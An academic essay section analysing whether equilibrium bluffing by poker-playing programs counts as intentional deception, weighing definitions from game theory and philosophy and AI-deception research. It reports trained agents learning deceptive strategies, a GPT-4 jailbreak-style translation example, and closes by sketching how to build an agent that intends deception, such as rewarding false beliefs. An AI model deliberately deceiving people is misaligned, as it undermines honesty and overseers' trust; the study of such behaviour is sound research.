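They would then face the same problem as with the explicit range, because the activity could represent either an opponent's belief or how often a piece the network treats that way is a bomb. To separate the two, they could test the network against opponents with different beliefs about how it bluffs, while keeping its strategy and the public record the same. A network that sees only its own pieces and the moves so far couldn't respond to the difference in beliefs until the opponents' moves revealed it.

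## Whether an equilibrium bluff is intentional deception

A's bet with the queen is intentional deception only if it gave B a false belief and A made it for that purpose. Both conditions are hard to establish, because B's belief is right on average and the bluff earns A nothing on average.

### What the bet does to B's belief

Suppose B knows that A bets with every ace and half the queens. B's *credence* in the ace (the probability B assigns to A holding it) is 1/2 before A acts and 2/3 after a bet. The table shows how B's credence in A's actual card changes in twelve typical deals.

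| A's card and action | Deals | Credence in the true card before | Credence in the true card after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace, bets | 6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Queen, bets | 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Queen, checks | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the three deals where A bluffs, the bet lowers B's credence in A's true card from 1/2 to 1/3. But six of the nine bets come from an ace, so 2/3 is the right credence in an ace for someone who has seen the bet but not the card. Over all twelve deals, B's average credence in the true card rises from 1/2 to 2/3. B therefore learns something from watching A play, though less than if A never bluffed, in which case the average would rise to 1.

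So B is misled about this card but has an accurate idea of what A's bets mean. Definitions of deception differ over which of these matters.

### Definitions that leave out intention

In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues describe the deception they find in general-purpose AI systems as behaviour that "systematically" causes false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth. They also list Pluribus's bluffs as deception. The word "systematically" makes the three-card game a less clear case, because every bluff lowers B's credence in the true card but A's strategy as a whole raises it. Park and colleagues say that only some of their cases are best explained by the system representing the user's beliefs.

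A 2025 survey with the same main title, *AI Deception*, defines deception as inducing false beliefs "to secure self-beneficial outcomes", and bases this on research into how animals mislead each other. But A's bluffs benefit A only in the deals where A has the ace, so an equilibrium bluff meets this definition only if the false belief can occur in one deal and the benefit in another.

A functional definition classifies a behaviour by its function, whatever the actor thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) quotes Smith's functional definition of lying, which covers any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or "to deprive them of true information". The second half fits A's bluffs well, since they stop B from concluding that every bet means an ace.

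*Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online essay, asks whether a predator that copies its prey's mating flashes is still deceiving them once they have adapted. By then the prey treat a flash as possibly coming from a predator, so it no longer pushes their estimates in the wrong direction. The essay cites Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis as accepting that the predator no longer deceives its prey, while agreeing that it seems to. B has adapted to A's bluffs in much the same way, but B still learns something from a bet, because A is twice as likely to bet an ace as a queen.

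Economists disagree on the same point. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, judges a message by comparing the belief it produces with the belief another message would have produced. Sending message m is deceptive if the sender could have sent some message n such that

μ(· | m) = p × μ(· | n) + (1 − p) × ρ

Here μ(· | m) is the receiver's belief after m, 0 ≤ p < 1, and ρ is a belief that assigns the truth probability zero. The belief after n must assign the truth a positive probability. The receiver's belief after m is a mixture of the belief n would have produced and one that rules out the truth.

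If A checked with the queen, B would be certain that A had the queen. After a bet, B assigns probability 1/3 to the queen and 2/3 to the ace, so p is 1/3 and betting the queen is deceptive. Betting the ace isn't deceptive, because a check would have left B certain that A had the queen.

Sobel calls a deceptive message a *bluff* if the sender would have done better by sending a different message to a receiver who knew the truth. Betting the queen is a bluff by this definition, because if B could see the card, A would lose 2 chips by betting and nothing by checking. Sobel adds that a player who mixes actions at random in the equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is nearly always bluffing in this sense.

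B loses nothing on average from this deception. If A checks the queen, B wins 2 chips. If A bets it, B wins 4 half the time and 0 the other half. Sobel proves that deception harms the receiver under certain conditions, but the proof assumes that a message doesn't itself change what the receiver can win, and a bet does. UC Irvine's *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (2024) announces a talk by Sobel on a family of definitions of deception. Under each definition, behaviour is deceptive exactly when it harms any player whose preferences belong to a corresponding class.

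Other economists count a belief as false only if the evidence doesn't support it. Sobel quotes Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who consider such beliefs "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". On their view A's bluff doesn't deceive B, and Ahmadi and colleagues likewise see no deception in a publicly known mixed strategy. Sobel replies that a rational receiver isn't deceived on average but can be deceived on particular occasions. Sobel's view seems closer to ordinary usage, since a shopper who knows that one seller in three exaggerates is still misled when one of them does.

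In *A Theory of Deception*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2010) show how unsupported beliefs can arise in a kind of equilibrium if players have only coarse knowledge of each other's strategies. In an earlier working paper, *Towards a theory of deception*, players know only how others behave on average over groups of situations.

Sobel describes one of Ettinger and Jehiel's examples, in which two players, Row and Column, play a zero-sum game twice. Row is equally likely to be a simple type, who plays Up both times, or a rational type, who plays Up and then Down. Both types start with Up, so the first move reveals nothing about Row's type. But Column knows only that the rational type plays Up half the time overall, and so calculates a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3 chance that Row is the simple type. Column therefore prepares for another Up. If Row is the rational type, Row plays Down and Column loses 7 points,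 whereas Column would have lost nothing with the other reply.

Column's credence rises from 1/2 to 2/3, exactly as B's does after a bet. B's increase is correct, but Column's credence should have stayed at 1/2. Unlike A's equilibrium bluff, Row's trick depends on the opponent misunderstanding the strategy being played.

### Definitions that require intention

According to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to deceive is to "intentionally cause to have a false belief" that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. One variant requires only that the deceiver doesn't believe the claim is true. Another also includes cases where the deceiver causes the victim to keep a false belief.

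Some philosophers think people can deceive by accident. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers, however, would say Steffi misled Paul without deceiving him.

The traditional definition doesn't require a statement, so a bet can deceive without being a lie. The definition does require a false belief, and it is unclear whether B's credence of 2/3 that A has the ace counts as a belief. It does if believing something means thinking it more likely than not, but not if it means being nearly certain.

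Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition from earlier work by Ward and others that avoids this problem by looking at behaviour. One agent deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold:

- The deceiver intentionally causes the other's decision.
- The other agent falsely believes the claim.
- The deceiver doesn't believe it.

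An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that the claim was false.

If B could see A's card, B would fold to an ace and call a queen. So when A bluffs, B counts as believing that A has the ace only if B folds. Yet B's credence in the ace is 2/3 whether B folds or calls, and the two cases differ only in B's random choice. Whether B counts as believing it therefore depends on whether the bluff worked, not on what B thought. To apply the definition, we also need to know whether A intentionally caused B's decision.

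### A test of intention

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) develops this into a test of whether another action would have been just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

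Alice, for example, waters her plants to make them grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would still have started the fire if something else had been sure to destroy the car, so destroying it was a side effect.

More formally, let π be the agent's strategy, π̂ an alternative strategy, U the agent's payoff and E its average. A set of outcomes Y provides the agent's reason for choosing π if

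E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. The agent intends the outcomes in such a minimal set. Ward and colleagues apply the same rule to the situations in which each outcome is fixed, so an agent can intend an outcome in some situations and not in others.

Now let π be betting the queen and π̂ be checking it. Both average 0 chips, so the inequality holds without fixing anything, and the smallest set is empty. Therefore, when A holds the queen, A intends neither B's fold nor B's false belief. Halpern's definition also requires a minimal set and gives the same answer.

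This is an odd result for a move most people would consider deliberate. Testing A's whole strategy instead of a single bet is more informative. Suppose B knows how A plays and adjusts to it, calling half the time against the equilibrium strategy and never if A never bluffs. A then averages 1.5 chips with the equilibrium strategy and 1 without bluffs. If we instead hold B's calling rate against the ace at one half, A can stop bluffing and still average 1.5.

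So by including bluffs in the strategy, A intends B to call when A has the ace. B makes those calls because B correctly believes that A sometimes bluffs, so the strategy depends on a true belief.

How a solver finds the bluffing rate complicates this. CFR bluffs more when its bluffs have been succeeding, so successful bluffs are part of the reason the program bluffs. But they raise the rate only until betting the queen wins no more chips on average than checking it. The solver also tracks only the chips won, not whether B was wrong.

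Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test for systems whose goals and beliefs we can't inspect, in which we guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes its behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the far end of the level. One trained agent kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped running to the end when the coin was in front of it.

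The behavioural test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always acts optimally and prefers one strategy to another only when it earns strictly more. An equilibrium bluffer that mixes two equally good actions doesn't meet the second condition, so the proof doesn't cover it.

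Suppose we fix B's calling rate at 1/2. Betting and checking the queen are then equally good for A, so CFR bets it half the time. In the three-card game, that is already A's equilibrium bluffing rate, so nothing changes. But in the version where A should bluff with 1/6 of the losing hands, A's bluffing rate would rise to 1/2. By the behavioural test, this change would show an intention, even though it came only from CFR's default of choosing evenly between equally good actions.

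### A bluff that changes no belief

If A has the ace nine times in ten, A bets every hand and B always folds. B's credence in the ace is 0.9 both before and after the bet. The bet works because B must risk 2 chips to see A's card. After a check, B would see it for free and win 2 chips one time in ten.

This bluff does earn something, because betting the queen wins 2 chips and checking wins 0. If B would give up the pot even after a check, A would do just as well by checking. A therefore intends B to give up the pot. But A doesn't intend B's belief, because both players show their cards after a check, so fixing B's credence at 0.9 wouldn't help A there.

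Under the definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, this bluff is deception even though it doesn't change B's credence, while the ordinary equilibrium bluff, which does change it, is not deception. In their own example, which has the same structure, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and can defend or retreat. The opponent wants to attack only a weak player. The player always defends, and the opponent attacks only after a retreat.

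The opponent learns nothing from seeing the player defend, but Sahbane and colleagues classify a weak player's defence as deception. Under their definition, the deceiver must intend the other player's decision but need not intend a false belief.

They also trained agents in this game, and an agent trained in the ordinary way learned the deceptive strategy. Agents learned the honest strategy when training cut the link between their action and the opponent's decision, or when an automatic check rejected any strategy that met the definition of deception. In another game, where an agent could earn points only by influencing its opponent, cutting the link left the agent with nothing to learn, while agents trained with the automatic check still played honestly. Both games are tiny and have obvious best strategies. The results show that a program can apply the definition, but not that the definition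 identifies deception correctly.

Sobel compares a bet with the available alternatives, not with B's earlier belief. In the game with nine aces in ten, whether betting the queen is deceptive depends on what B would conclude from a check, which never happens in this equilibrium. The bet is deceptive if B would take a check as proof of the queen, but not if B would learn nothing from a check.

The variant of the traditional definition that covers prolonging a false belief might also apply, because B would have seen the queen after a check. But this variant requires A to intend that B stay mistaken, and A intends only that B fold.

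### Whether A aims at the fold or the false belief

To test whether A could ever aim at B's belief itself, we need two actions that cost B the same to call but leave B with different beliefs. Suppose B is convinced that A bets with the left hand only when holding the ace, so B folds to left-handed bets and calls right-handed ones. A knows this, holds the queen and bets with the left hand, which wins 2 chips, while a right-handed bet would lose 2.

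If B were sure to believe in the ace either way, the right hand would work just as well, so by Ward and colleagues' test A intends B's false belief. A also intends the fold, since the right hand would work just as well if B were sure to fold. In this case A clearly deceives B on purpose, even though A cares only about chips.

Now suppose that B folds to left-handed bets out of superstition and has no belief about what they mean. A still intends B to fold, but whether A is trying to deceive B depends on whether A thinks the trick works by giving B a false belief.

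Halpern makes a similar point with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a loop, where hitting one man will stop it. If we treat hitting the man and his resulting death as separate events, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him, because that stops the trolley, but does not intend to kill him. If we treat them as one event, whoever pulls the lever intends his death. Halpern concludes that intention depends on which variables we include in the model.

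Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in the agent's own model, the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its payoff. For a bluff, that model is the program's. ReBeL computes B's reply from the range after the bet, so the range lies between the bet and the fold. A program with fixed betting frequencies and no range has nothing in that position. Being on the path isn't enough for intent, because A may have nothing to gain from the outcome, as the queen bet showed.

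### Whether ranges narrow the gap

These results allow us to assess an argument that ranges bring a program closer to intentional deception:

1. To deceive intentionally, a program must represent the victim's belief, have the goal that this belief be false, and act because of both.
2. A program that computes with ranges has something like the representation.
3. Its bluffs depend on that representation.
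4. Such a program is therefore closer to intentional deception than one that bluffs without ranges, and what it mainly lacks is the goal.

Some definitions conflict with the opening premise. Sahbane and colleagues define belief and intention entirely through behaviour, so a lookup table could count as a deceiver. This standard would be convenient for an outsider who can't see inside a program, but it makes ranges irrelevant, and two programs that bluff identically deceive equally. Anyone who thinks ranges are relevant must already accept something like the premise. Sobel's account supports the premise. He says that deception, unlike lying, requires the sender to have a "theory of mind", by which he means a model of how the audience will interpret the message.

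One objection to the second premise is that the range describes an informed onlooker rather than the person at the table. This doesn't defeat the premise, because people can intend to deceive someone they have never met. The writer of a misleading advertisement, for example, has only a typical reader in mind. But the writer imagines a reader who will be taken in, whereas the program's assumed opponent knows exactly how often it bluffs. That opponent can be wrong about the card on a particular hand but not about the program's strategy. The range can therefore represent the kind of false belief that Sobel's definition covers, but not the confusion that Row exploits in Ettinger and Jehiel's example.

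The dependence in the third premise is real, since changing a program's range changes how often it bluffs. The program can still be acting because of its range when a random number decides whether it bets this particular queen. Similarly, a player who has decided to bluff half the time might use the second hand of a watch to choose when, and would still be bluffing on purpose. The player's intention concerns the strategy, so we should apply the test to the strategy too, where the intended outcome was that B call when the bet was made with the ace.

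DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games maximize chips or some other game score, and nothing in their objectives rewards an opponent's mistakes. But an opponent's false belief can be a means to winning chips. Confidence tricksters usually want money, and they still deceive people intentionally. Ward and colleagues' test treats useful steps towards a goal as intended. By that test, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, and A intended B to misread the left-handed bet.

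The reply refutes the claim that a program interested only in chips can't intend to deceive, but it doesn't show that an equilibrium bluffer does intend to. For B's false belief about the queen to be A's means of winning chips, it has to contribute something, and in equilibrium it earns A no more than checking would. When the ace has probability 0.9, the bluff does earn more, but only because of the amount B must put in to call. So B's being wrong about the queen isn't A's reason for betting it in either case.

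The argument's conclusion is therefore partly right. Unlike a table of betting frequencies, a range gives the program a place in its calculations for an opponent's belief. But the program still lacks a goal that is a large part of what we mean by intentional deception, and more accurate ranges would not bring it closer to having that goal.

One way to make a program's bluffs intentional deception is to have it estimate what its actual opponent believes and choose bluffs that depend on the opponent being wrong. Southey and colleagues' program for Texas hold'em had some of the necessary parts, because it estimated how its opponent thought the program played. If such a program estimated that B thought it never bluffed, and bet every queen for that reason, it would pass the test for intending the fold. It would also pass the test for intending the false belief if it had a choice like the one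 between the left and right hands.

The other change is to reward A directly for giving B a false belief. Tian and colleagues trained partners with a bonus for making each other's beliefs more accurate. If researchers reversed the sign of that bonus and trained an agent to play A, the agent would have a reason to bet the queen even when it expected B to call.
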